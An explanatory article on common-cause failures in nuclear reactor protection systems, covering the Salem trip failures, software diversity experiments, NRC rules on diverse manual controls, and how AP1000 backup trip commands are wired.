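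Westinghouse plants like Salem did not have to install a diverse scram system. NRC staff proposed one after the Salem failures, but the agency decided against it in December 1984. According to the NRC's 2003 review, these plants had less need for one because rising water temperature during a failed trip would normally reduce their power enough to keep the pressure within limits. The NRC expected this feedback to be too weak for only about 1 percent of the time between refuelings, compared with up to half of that time at the other pressurized water reactors.

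Westinghouse plants instead send the automatic signal to the shunt coil as well. This corrects the weakness found at Salem, but the plants still depend on the same breakers.

### Did the rule reduce the risk?

The NRC concluded in 2003 that it had. The agency's advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2001), had agreed with the general conclusions of an earlier draft. The NRC's goal was that a failed trip should lead to potentially core-damaging conditions no more than once in 100,000 years of reactor operation. It estimated the risk by multiplying the number of automatic scrams per year, the chance that the trip system fails, and the chance that the remaining measures fail too. For Westinghouse plants this gave

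0.5 × 0.000021 × 0.047 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷

or about once in 2 million years. On average, all four manufacturers' reactors met the goal.

Much of the improvement came from fewer scrams. When the NRC issued the rule, it also urged utilities to reduce them, and the average fell from about four per reactor in 1983 to one every two years by the late 1990s. That alone cut the estimated risk by a factor of eight, and the review suggests that it lowered risk more than did the equipment installed to limit the damage from a failed trip. The rule also cost less than expected, about $166 million for 102 plants instead of $354 million, largely because the new equipment caused fewer false trips than analysts had predicted.

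These estimates depend heavily on the reliability figure. The low failure rates come from models of individual components and from data that begin in 1984, after both Browns Ferry and Salem. The review also gives rates based on all demands up to 1995, which include those two events. With those rates, the same formula gives about 2 in a million per year for Westinghouse reactors, which still meets the goal, and about 2 in 100,000 per year for boiling water reactors, which is above the goal.

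The higher rates probably overstate the risk, since plants have corrected both faults. But the lower rates may understate it, because a model includes only the kinds of failure its builders thought of. The review describes one kind that nobody had considered when the NRC wrote the rule. Plants had begun using their fuel for longer, and some fuel assemblies became distorted, so control rods went in slowly or incompletely.

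The affected rods were only a fraction of those needed for a shutdown, and they did not lead the NRC to change its estimates. But if enough rods jammed, a diverse scram system would not help, because it releases the same rods as the main one. Operators would then have to stop the chain reaction with boron.

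## Why is shared software a harder problem than shared hardware?

Copies of a program contain the same mistakes, so a situation that makes one copy fail will usually make them all fail. The worn latches at Salem left signs that better testing and maintenance could have caught, but a software mistake can be present in every division from the day of installation and show no sign until it causes a failure during an accident. Testing can rarely rule this out, and having several teams write the program separately helps less than engineers once hoped.

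### Four computers, one mistake

In a digital plant, each division typically has its own computer, but the computers may all run the same program. Their sensors measure the same reactor, so the computers receive nearly the same readings at nearly the same time. Rolland and Schneider (2022), in *Lessons Learned in PRA Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, warn that these similar inputs could make the common software fail in every division. Voting between the divisions does not protect against this failure, because the computers all produce the same output.

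Small differences between machines running the same software give some protection against their failing together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites a study of Tandem computers, which ran the same software on two loosely synchronized machines. The pairs kept working through 82 percent of software failures, since many of these depended on the exact state of one machine. In another experiment, researchers reran failing programs on slightly altered inputs. The programs failed again anywhere from 0 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the fault, and a designer cannot know in advance which kind of fault a protection system contains.

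Digital equipment also tends to combine functions that older plants kept in separate devices, so one defect might stop both the reactor trip and the emergency cooling, or start equipment that isn't needed. The NRC notes that a partial start can be worse than none. If one division of emergency cooling starts by mistake while the displays show a complete success, operators may take longer to sort out the problem than if the system had sent no signal.

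### Why a defect has no wear-out rate

Engineers can run a thousand relays until they fail and calculate how long one lasts. Software does not wear out. Its latent defects, or unnoticed mistakes, are there from the start, and the program fails whenever the exact conditions that trigger one occur.

Probability still matters because nobody knows which conditions the plant will meet. Littlewood and colleagues define a protection program's chance of failure as the total probability of the demands it would handle wrongly. If a program fails only when pressure and water level fall in a certain pattern, and 1 in 10,000 demands follows that pattern, its chance of failure on a given demand is 1 in 10,000. The same software could therefore be more reliable at one plant than at another. Engineers can rarely calculate this probability, because if they knew which demands to include, they would fix the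 defect.

Debugging tends to remove the most troublesome faults first. In one large set of IBM problem reports, a third of the faults each appeared only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Finding and fixing one of these takes a lot of testing and barely improves reliability.

Testers can instead run the finished program on many realistic demands and count the failures. If it fails once in 1,000 demands, its chance of surviving 4,600 in a row is

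0.999⁴⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

or 1 percent. A run of 4,600 successes therefore gives 99 percent confidence that the program is at least that reliable. Showing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 successes. If the program fails along the way, the cautious course is to fix it and start counting again. Engineers completed a test of this kind on the protection software for Sizewell B, a British pressurized water reactor.

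Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. This is true of aircraft controls, where the usual target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate would require 4.6 billion hours of testing, or more than 500,000 years. Targets for reactor protection are much less strict, so testing can provide useful evidence if the test demands resemble real ones.

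### What it would take to test everything

The NRC lets an applicant rule out a software common-cause failure by testing, but only if the tests cover every combination of inputs, every sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change between operating modes. Testers must also check every output in each test.

Consider a modest system that reads four sensors and converts each reading into a 12-bit number, which has 4,096 possible values. The number of combinations is

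4,096⁴ = 2⁴⁸ ≈ 280 trillion

Testing every possible set of readings would take about 8,900 years at 1,000 tests a second. A program that also stores the previous set, perhaps to calculate how fast the pressure is falling, would need tests of every pair of sets. At the same rate, testing all of the roughly 8 × 10²⁸ pairs would take about 180 million times the age of the universe.

A device with ten on-off inputs has only 1,024 input combinations. Testing them all takes about a second, and testing every sequence of three combinations would take 12 days. The NRC therefore expects full testing to be possible only for a few relatively simple designs.

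People who test physical equipment can usually skip most cases. For example, a relay that works at 100 and 110 volts will almost certainly work at 105. Testers can't assume the same of software, because a programmer can write an instruction that applies only to a single value.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Copies of a program share its mistakes, so separate teams could each write their own version and put the outputs to a vote. This approach, called N-version programming, dates from the 1970s and has recently been revived by cheap AI-written code, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). It could greatly improve reliability if the programs fail independently.

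Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known test of that assumption. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to check radar echoes against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. After each version had passed 200 test cases, the researchers ran it on a million random cases and compared its answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

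Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened only about 126 times.

| Programs failing on the same case | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
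| 8 | 2 |

A gap this large is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounded the numbers. More than one student forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a line. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

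Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They called its programming process casual and its 200 acceptance tests inadequate, and argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA study of six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

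In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the students had done their own testing before the 200 cases, which served only as a screen. The programs failed on average 7 times in 10,000, a lower rate than in any of the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The UCLA study had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make two programs fail on the same input. Its 64-page specification also dictated many of the algorithms, so the programmers had less room to differ.

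The most persuasive part of the reply is a replication, reported in Eckhardt and colleagues' *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. A NASA-led team of four universities produced 20 programs using methods close to UCLA's. The team, which included one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent. This makes it hard to blame the original result on careless students. The critics had a better point about scale, since the 1986 programs had at most about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson themselves cautioned that the result might not extend to other programs, so reactor software might not show the same tenfold excess.

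Diversity still helped in the experiment. Groups of three versions, voting by majority, failed on average 4 times in 100,000, about 17 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the expected rate would have been roughly once in a million. Results also varied widely, and some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

### Hard inputs are hard for everyone

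Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why separate teams can work in complete isolation and still produce programs that fail together. They gave each input *x* a difficulty, θ(*x*), equal to the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. For two programs chosen at random,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

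E is the average over all the inputs the system will receive, and Var is the variance, which measures how much the difficulty differs between them. Independence would give (E[θ])² alone. A variance cannot be negative, so the true figure is at least (E[θ])², and equals it only if every input is equally difficult.

For example, suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each team's program has a 10 percent chance of failing on a hard input and no chance of failing on any other.

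| | Calculation | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both programs, if independent | 0.001 × 0.001 | 1 in a million |
| Both programs, in fact | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |

The two programs fail together 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. When one fails, the input must have been hard, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 0.1 percent to 10 percent.

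Adding versions can even make failure more likely on the hardest inputs. If 60 percent of programs would fail on some input, a majority vote among three chosen at random fails about 65 percent of the time.

Teams may do better if someone makes them work differently, for instance with different programming languages and testing methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to two methods, A and B, each with its own difficulties:

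P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is negative if the inputs that are hard under method A tend to be easy under method B. The two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the example, if each method had its own hard 1 percent of inputs and the two sets did not overlap, the programs would never fail together. But even a modest overlap removes most of the benefit. If the methods shared half of their hard inputs, both programs would fail together 5 times in 100,000, only a twofold improvement over using the same method twice. To do as well as programs that fail independently, the methods could share no more than 1 percent of their hard inputs.

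Measuring the overlap on a real project would require many programs written by each method, which nobody can afford. The theory therefore gives a good reason to force diversity but no practical way to estimate how much it will help. Airbus used diverse software in the A320, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Boeing was concerned that it would have to restrict the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

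The same theory is a reason to build a reactor's backup from hardwired circuits instead of a second program. A combination of readings that a programmer handles incorrectly is unlikely to make a relay circuit fail. But if engineers specify the wrong trip limit for both systems, both will use it.

### A thin operating record

Plant experience provides little evidence of how often digital safety systems fail together. Rolland and Schneider, who helped model a digital system that starts emergency generators and safety equipment in sequence, found minimal data on common-cause failures. The records of the few simultaneous digital hardware failures generally lacked detail. Hardware faults were also hard to tell from software faults, because technicians often have to restart the system when they replace a failed part, and the restart alone may have fixed the problem.

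Real demands on protection systems are also rare. At the late-1990s rate of one automatic scram per reactor every two years, 100 reactors running identical protection software would need 92 years to accumulate 4,600 demands.

Control systems that run all the time produce evidence much faster. *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* (Campbell, 2022), a paper for the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's policy organization, reports one utility's results after digital upgrades. Scrams linked to feedwater controls fell by 95 percent at its boiling water reactors. Scrams linked to turbine controls fell by 83 percent at its boiling water reactors and 74 percent at its pressurized water reactors. These results are good evidence that digital equipment can improve everyday operation, but they reveal little about software that has to respond to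 a rare accident.

Campbell also cites research by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry-funded body, which found that mistakes in system requirements were the leading contributor to the plant events it studied. A diverse system built to the same mistaken requirements would repeat the mistake. However, the research comes from a 2015 report on severe nuclear accidents and also covers requirements for equipment other than controls, so it does not establish what usually causes digital common-cause failures.

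### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

In 2022 the NRC staff told the agency's commissioners that there was too little experience to be confident in any estimate of the probability of a common-cause failure (Dorman 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). For the most important safety systems, the staff would therefore not approve a case based on the claim that good design had made such failures less likely. It would accept a bounding assessment, in which analysts assume a deliberately pessimistic probability and calculate how much it adds to the plant's risk.

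The industry argued that the NRC's policy reflected the early 1990s, when digital safety systems were new and software development standards were lacking. Campbell contended that modern hazard analysis could find dangerous design errors directly, and that relying on diversity by default added cost and complexity. In the trials he cites, engineers received digital designs without being told about the known defects in them. They found the defects, including some that the traditional diversity analysis had not handled well. These results are encouraging, but they do not show how many unknown defects the same engineers would miss.

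NEI's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023) turned this argument into a procedure, using methods developed by EPRI. Analysts list control actions that would be unsafe in some situation, such as failing to start a pump, and look for those that could occur in several redundant parts of the system at once. They then trace the possible causes and choose safeguards according to the risk. NEI considers the procedure effective at identifying the most likely and credible shared failures. Browns Ferry is a reason for some caution, because few people would have thought it credible that a shared drain could stop 76 control rods.

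Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), at Idaho National Laboratory and elsewhere, estimated the probability of software failure in *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*. They used test data where they had enough, and otherwise the chance of human error during development. In their model, replacing an older trip system with a four-division digital one cut the system's failure probability from 4.3 to 1.3 in a million. Jammed control rods accounted for 95 percent of the remaining failure probability, and software for almost none.

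But more than half of that improvement came from the trip breakers. A shared breaker failure was the largest item in the older model and a very small one in the new model. The result is therefore weaker evidence about software than the headline figures suggest. Bao and colleagues also say their method for systems with little test data gives only a rough estimate. That estimate can help engineers compare designs, but it is weak evidence that software defects hardly matter.

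A decision may not need a precise probability. Under the NRC's formula for Westinghouse plants, the risk from failed trips stays within the agency's goal if the trip system fails less than about 4 times in 10,000 demands. About 11,000 realistic test demands without a failure would support that figure with 99 percent confidence. However, the calculation covers only failed trips and assumes the defect leaves the plant's other safeguards working.

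## What must operators be able to do by hand under current rules?

In the United States, operators must be able to trip the reactor and start its main safety systems manually. If the protection system is digital, they normally also need displays and controls that keep working when its software fails. These don't have to be hardwired, and since 2023 a plant has been able to propose a different arrangement that is equally safe.

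### Regulations, policy and guidance

The requirements come from documents with different legal force.

| Document | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| General Design Criterion 22 | Regulation | Failures that affect redundant channels |
| 10 CFR 50.55a(h), which adopts the standards IEEE 279 and IEEE 603 | Regulation | Manual controls for protective actions |
| The four points on digital systems (1993, revised 2023) | Policy set by the NRC's commissioners | Shared digital failures and diverse manual controls |
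| Regulatory Guide 1.62 | Staff guidance for plants | One acceptable way to provide manual controls |
| Branch Technical Position 7-19, Revision 9 (2024) | Staff guidance for NRC reviewers | How to judge an application against the four points |

A plant must obey the regulations unless the NRC grants an exemption or approves an alternative. It does not have to follow Branch Technical Position 7-19, but the NRC requires applicants to identify where their designs differ from its review criteria and explain how their approach meets the regulations.

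Criterion 22 requires designers to use techniques "such as functional diversity or diversity in component design" to the extent practical, to prevent loss of the protection function. Functional diversity means using different measurements or actions for the same purpose, for example tripping the reactor on either high pressure or low water level. Two standards by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which the NRC made legally binding, require manual controls; Criterion 22 does not mention operators. Which standard applies depends on the plant's age, according to the NRC's 2025 proposal to update the rule.

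| Plant | What its protection system must meet |
|---|---|
| Construction permit before 1971 | The terms of its own license, or IEEE 603-1991 |
| Construction permit from 1971 to May 1999 | IEEE 279 or IEEE 603-1991 |
| Application since May 13, 1999 | IEEE 603-1991 |

Clause 4.17 of IEEE 279 requires a way to start each protective action by hand at the system level. This means one command starts a whole safety function, such as emergency injection, so operators don't have to start each pump and open each valve individually. No single failure in the manual, automatic or shared parts of the system may prevent the protective action from starting.

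Clause 6.2.1 of IEEE 603-1991 requires controls in the control room that let operators start the automatic protective actions in each division. These controls must require few separate operator actions and depend on as little equipment as possible. Other clauses cover actions that only operators can start and actions that keep the plant safe afterward.

Neither clause mentions software, so a switch that sent its signal through the protection computers might meet the standard but fail if the computers did. Regulatory Guide 1.62 covers manual controls for functions that the safety system normally starts automatically, and manual controls that serve as a diverse alternative to automatic actuation. One set of switches could serve both purposes if it met the standards' quality requirements and bypassed the digital equipment.

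### The four points

The NRC's commissioners adopted the four points in 1993, when manufacturers were designing new reactors with digital protection systems. The points apply when someone asks the NRC to approve a digital system, so a plant with relay-based protection does not have to add anything because of them. The current version appears in the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* (I&C stands for instrumentation and control). In outline, an applicant must:

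1. Assess the whole plant's defense in depth and diversity with the digital system installed, in as much detail as the system's importance to risk warrants.
2. Analyze each possible common-cause failure, using realistic assumptions, a risk calculation or both.
3. Show that the plant can reasonably prevent each failure or limit its effects, or that the failure adds little risk. If the applicant cannot show this for a failure that matters to risk, it must provide a diverse means of protection.
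4. Provide control room displays and controls, independent of the digital system and diverse from it, with which operators can start the critical safety functions and monitor the plant.

The main change in 2023 was to point 3. The 1993 version required a diverse means whenever a shared failure could disable a safety function. An applicant can now rely on other design techniques if it proves they are adequate, or it can show that the failure is not significant to risk. Regulators could therefore approve a digital protection system without a second automatic system as a backup.

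Point 3 also allows the diverse means to perform a different function from the one that failed, and to be either automatic or manual.

### What point 4 requires

Critical safety functions are those that prevent an immediate threat to the public. For today's water-cooled reactors, the NRC lists five: controlling the chain reaction, removing heat from the core, keeping enough coolant in the reactor, isolating the containment, and keeping the containment intact. Other kinds of reactor may have different critical safety functions, which an applicant can identify with a risk analysis.

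For each function, operators need a manual control in the main control room that acts on a whole system or division. They also need displays of the measurements they use to check that the function is working. For example, a manual switch for emergency injection would be of limited use if the only display of the reactor's water level had failed along with the protection computers.

"Independent and diverse" means that a failure of the digital system is unlikely to also affect these displays and controls. Designers usually achieve this by connecting the manual controls downstream of any equipment that the failure could disable. If the license allows the plant to run with one division permanently out of service, the diverse controls must work on at least one of the other divisions.

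Besides providing the switches, the applicant has to show through a human factors study that operators can carry out the manual actions reliably in the time available. The plant must also have written procedures for these actions and train its operators in them.

Point 4 does not literally require hardwiring, although the NRC staff originally wanted it to. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recounts the history in a 2022 letter, *SECY-22-0076, "Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures"*. In 1993 the staff proposed requiring safety-grade displays and controls, with the controls hardwired to the lowest level of the safety computer system. The commissioners deleted "safety-grade" and called the remaining details "highly prescriptive". They kept hardwiring as general guidance and let the staff judge case by case whether it was practical.

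An applicant could therefore propose a second digital panel with different equipment and software, but would have to show that one failure was unlikely to disable both. The experiments with separately written programs are a reason to be cautious about such claims. The case is much easier to prove for simple wired switches.

The commissioners decided that the diverse controls need not be safety-related, but the IEEE standards still require certain manual controls to match the quality of the protection system. A plant that builds its diverse controls to a lower standard must therefore have a separate set of manual controls that meets the legal requirement.

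### The dispute over relaxing it

In 2022 the industry asked the NRC to rethink the policy. Campbell, writing for NEI, argued that the staff had misread Criterion 22. In its guidance at the time, the staff stated that the criterion required functional diversity to the extent practical, but Campbell pointed out that the criterion requires "design techniques" and mentions diversity only as an example. This is a fair reading of the text, and it supports the wider choice of techniques that point 3 now allows.

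Campbell also argued that diverse systems can cause harm. He cited aviation experts who say the added complexity has contributed to errors that led to aircraft accidents. He added that the cost of diverse systems discourages plants from replacing obsolete equipment with more reliable digital systems. NEI offered a sample policy with three points and no equivalent of point 4. In it, manual action was one of several measures a plant could choose.

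NEI later asked the NRC to let risk analysis determine how point 4 applied, but the staff refused. Dorman, the NRC's executive director for operations, gave two reasons in his August 2022 paper to the commissioners. First, point 4 clarified how to meet existing regulations, including the manual-control clauses of the IEEE standards. Second, without independent displays and controls, a shared digital failure would leave operators unable to start the critical safety functions by hand. A plant could still request an exemption or an approved alternative, but the staff would tell the commissioners before deciding on the request.

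The staff's second reason is more convincing than the first. NEI's arguments about complexity are strongest against a second automatic system, which needs its own sensors and logic and can start equipment at the wrong time. They are weaker against a small set of manual controls, which do nothing until someone uses them. Hazard analysis might make a shared failure less likely, but operators would still need a way to respond if it missed a defect.

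The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the staff's overall plan in November 2022 but worried that the rewritten point 4 left out the 1993 discussion of hardwiring. It asked the commissioners to confirm that the earlier positions still applied. The committee also listed a manual backup "not dependent on software" among the important principles for digital safety systems, a stricter position than point 4.

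In May 2023 the commissioners approved the staff's proposal with changes that partly met the industry's request. They described the critical safety functions as "risk-informed", which allows an applicant to use risk analysis in identifying them. They also added a sentence that lets an applicant propose a different approach to point 4 if the plant's design has "a commensurate level of safety". Neither change was in the version the committee had reviewed.

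The NRC has not defined commensurate safety with a number. The reviewers' guidance generally still applies four of its criteria to an alternative:

- Operators can perform the manual actions reliably.
- They have procedures and training for them.
- The equipment is of adequate quality.
- The digital failure does not disable the controls.

Reviewers apply these criteria wherever the controls are located, so an applicant might propose putting some controls outside the main control room. Designers of a reactor that shuts down and cools itself without commands might also justify fewer manual controls, but they would have to show that no important action still needed one.

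### How an applicant assesses a digital failure

Suppose an applicant wants to replace a plant's relay-based protection system with a digital one. The applicant first decides how important the system is. Reactor trip and emergency cooling controls are in the highest category and need a detailed assessment. A control room chiller is also safety-related, but its failure matters less because operators have time to shut down the plant. The applicant must assess connected systems by the standard for the most important one.

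The applicant then tries to rule out shared failures. It can build diversity into the digital system itself, so that each part can perform the safety function alone. The parts cannot share a power supply, memory or communications equipment whose failure could stop the safety function, or a maintenance tool that could corrupt them all. Exhaustive testing is another option, but only for very simple devices. The third option is a safeguard such as a watchdog timer, which puts equipment into its safe state when the software stops responding. A watchdog timer works only against certain defects, because software can keep running and still produce wrong outputs.

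For any failure that remains, the applicant can assume that it happens and calculate what the plant does next. The calculation covers each event in the plant's accident analysis separately. For a loss of feedwater, analysts might assume that the digital system sends no trip signal and starts no emergency feedwater. They can use the reactor's actual operating power instead of a pessimistic one. They can also count on any equipment that the failure leaves working, such as the backup that the ATWS rule requires, if it responds to the same event and does not share the defect. The results must stay within these limits:

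| | Expected disturbance | Postulated accident |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation dose | 10 percent of the guideline value | The full guideline value |
| Reactor's pressure boundary | Must stay intact | Must stay intact |
| Containment | No separate limit | Must stay intact |

For newer US plants, the main guideline value is a dose of 25 rem (250 millisieverts) to a person at the edge of the exclusion area, the zone around the reactor that the plant controls, during the worst two hours, so ten percent is 2.5 rem. These limits are looser than the usual ones for expected disturbances, which require the plant to stay within the design limits of its fuel. If a digital failure occurs during such a disturbance, some fuel damage may be acceptable.

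The digital system could also start equipment by mistake. Applicants treat this as an event that begins an accident, and do not have to assume that a separate accident occurs at the same time.

### How reliable would the backup have to be?

The 2023 policy also lets applicants use a risk calculation. Under the NRC guidance, a shared failure is not significant to risk if it adds less than one in a million per year to the chance of core damage and less than one in ten million per year to the chance of a large early release. A large early release is a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby have had time to get away.

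The most cautious version of the calculation assumes that the digital system is certain to fail when needed. As an illustration, suppose the plant has 0.1 disturbances a year that require protection, or one every ten years. Suppose also that the core is damaged whenever the backup fails too. If *p* is the chance that the backup fails, the added risk of core damage is

0.1 × 1 × *p* per year

To keep this below 10⁻⁶, *p* must be less than 10⁻⁵. The backup can fail no more than once in 100,000 demands.

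No manual backup is likely to be that reliable. If operators succeeded 99 percent of the time, as one study of Westinghouse trip systems assumed they would when a trip signal was present, the added risk would be

0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³ per year

which is 1,000 times the threshold. Adding a diverse automatic system that fails once in 1,000 demands would bring the risk down to about one in a million, right at the threshold. That assumes that the automatic system and the operators fail independently, which would be doubtful if both relied on the same sensors.

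The large-release threshold can require a more reliable backup than the core-damage threshold does. The two would require the same reliability if one in ten core-damage accidents led to a large early release. If the digital failure also left the containment open, so that every core-damage accident led to such a release, the backup could fail no more than once in a million demands.

Equipment that is rarely needed passes the calculation much more easily. If the initiating event happened once in 10,000 years, a backup that failed once in 100 demands would be enough to meet the core-damage threshold.

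An applicant may also assume that the digital system fails less often. If it failed once in 1,000 demands, the plant in the first example could reach the threshold with a backup that failed once in 100. The applicant would have to show that the figure was conservative, which is difficult because the operating record is limited, and that the plant still had adequate defense in depth.

The NRC may still approve a design that exceeds a threshold, but the failure is then significant to risk, so the applicant must prove that its other safeguards are adequate or provide a diverse means. The diverse means does not have to meet the one-in-100,000 figure. A design that passes the risk test must still meet the separate requirement for manual controls under point 4.

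### What other regulators require

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards that countries can adopt as their own rules. Its design requirements call for diverse means of performing essential safety functions if designers cannot show with high confidence that computer-based equipment is reliable enough. Like the US policy, they do not specify which technology to use.

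Britain relies less on detailed rules and expects each operator to make the case that its plant is safe. When British regulators reviewed the EPR, a French-designed pressurized water reactor, they objected to its heavy dependence on computer-based systems. The designers added a computer-free safety system to the British version. Finland's regulator also wanted a hardwired backup at Olkiluoto 3, the Finnish EPR.

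In these two cases, regulators obtained a backup without software through their review of a particular design. US policy would in principle also accept a second computer system as the backup if the applicant showed that it was unlikely to fail together with the first.

### Changes under way

In December 2025 the NRC proposed adopting the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, and it took comments until February 17, 2026. The 2018 edition has a new clause on common-cause failure, but only its first sentence would be binding. That sentence requires the design and development of a safety system to address common-cause failures that could degrade or defeat its function. The NRC would treat the rest of the clause as guidance because it omits some options that the 2023 policy allows. Applicants would still have a wide choice of methods for addressing these failures.

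In July 2026, the NRC followed with a much larger proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. It runs to more than 550 pages, and the public had until August 31 to comment, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The proposal's summary of major changes lists no change to 50.55a(h), the rule behind the manual-control clauses. The proposal would let plants request alternatives to every part of 50.55a, but they can already do so for paragraph (h). To win approval, a plant must show either that its alternative is acceptably safe or that following the rule would cause hardship without a compensating gain in safety.

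Other parts of the July proposal could matter more. Applicants could depart from the general design criteria, including Criterion 22, by justifying the departure in their application, without a formal exemption. New definitions and draft guidance could also shorten the list of accidents that applicants analyze, because applicants would generally no longer have to consider initiating events expected less than once in a million years. The realistic analysis of a digital failure covers the events in the accident analysis, so a shorter list would mean fewer cases to check.

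The proposal would also let plants use risk calculations to pass one of the tests in 10 CFR 50.59, the rule on which modifications a plant can make without asking the NRC first. To pass that test, a change must cause no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of equipment malfunctions. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) gives the proposed limits. A change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million per year to the chance of core damage and less than 5 in 100 million to the chance of a large early release. The plant's total risk would also have to stay below set limits.

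These limits are half the thresholds for a shared digital failure. In the earlier example, if the digital system were certain to fail, the backup could fail no more than once in 200,000 demands. A utility replacing its protection system would therefore probably have to argue that the digital system is less likely to fail, and it would judge that probability itself.

The committee broadly supported the proposal but warned that removing detailed requirements could introduce new weaknesses. Plants would still have to maintain defense in depth and safety margins, but the committee found little guidance on how they should judge whether they had done so. It recommended that NRC staff concentrate on these judgments in early audits. The committee also found a gap in a proposed set of quality rules that some plants could choose to use. The rules for digital control software would cover safety functions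 under design-basis conditions, but not equipment that a plant relies on for defense in depth without classing it as safety-related, which could easily include a diverse digital backup.

In November 2026 the NRC published a draft that addresses digital protection systems. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that it would revise guidance from 2002 and a 2018 supplement, the NRC's *Designing Digital Upgrades in Instrumentation and Control Systems*. Some readers had thought the guidance barred plants from using 50.59 to replace their reactor trip and emergency cooling controls. The NRC called this "a mistaken impression" and would remove the wording that led to it. Comments are due 30 days after the scheduled publication date of November 20, and the staff will consider them before deciding whether to issue the revision.

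The manual-control clauses would remain law under the draft, but the four points govern how NRC staff review applications. If a utility concluded that it could install a digital protection system under 50.59, it would not submit an application, and no reviewer would check the system's diverse displays and controls beforehand. Inspectors could still find a problem later, but the system would already be protecting the reactor.

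The 2018 supplement describes a "qualitative assessment", which considers the system's design features, the quality of its development and its operating history. Under Branch Technical Position 7-19, this assessment is enough to rule out a shared failure only in less important systems. For a reactor trip system, NRC reviewers would require a more detailed assessment from the utility.

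## How does a backup command reach the equipment when the main computers have failed?

A backup command reaches the equipment if it enters the circuit after the last component that the fault could have disabled. A switch can trip the reactor by cutting the current between the protection computers and the trip breakers. Starting emergency injection requires separate wires from the control room to the valves or pumps. Designs follow this rule to different degrees, and many backups share sensors, breakers or control circuits with the main system.

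### Tripping the reactor by cutting the current

The AP1000's digital protection system has four divisions, each controlling two trip breakers. The control room has two manual trip controls, and the *AP1000 Design Control Document* describes what happens when an operator uses either.

1. Contacts in the control open the circuits that carry power from the voting logic to the breakers' undervoltage coils. Without power, the coils release all eight breakers.
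2. Other contacts cut the power to a set of relays. When these relays drop out, current flows to the shunt coils, which also open the breakers.
3. The open breakers cut off power to the control rod drives, and the rods fall.

The switch's contacts are wired after the voting logic, so they work regardless of what the computers are doing. If a software fault leaves the computers' outputs switched on, opening the contacts still cuts the current to the undervoltage coils. A switch that only sent a message to the computers would depend on working software.

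This control would still fail if the breakers jammed, as they did at Salem when the automatic signal arrived. The AP1000 has a second manual trip that does not use those breakers. It belongs to the diverse actuation system, a separate automatic and manual system that can trigger key safety actions if the protection system fails. This trip opens the field breakers of the motor-generator sets that power the rod drives. A generator needs current in its field windings to produce a voltage, so opening the field breakers cuts power to the rod drives.

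| Where the manual command enters | Computers stuck with outputs on | Trip breakers jammed | Control rods jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the protection computers | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Between the computers and the trip breakers | Works | Fails | Fails |
| At the motor-generator sets | Works | Works | Fails |

Moving the command further downstream defeats more faults, but no electrical switch can free a jammed rod.

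### Starting injection by supplying the current

In the AP1000, emergency injection begins with two tanks of cold borated water, called core makeup tanks. Operators can open them from the control room in two ways.

The first route uses safety-related controls, which send their position to the protection system. The protection system then opens the tanks' valves. The same controls also trip the reactor. This route meets the strictest quality rules, but a software fault in the protection system could block the injection command.

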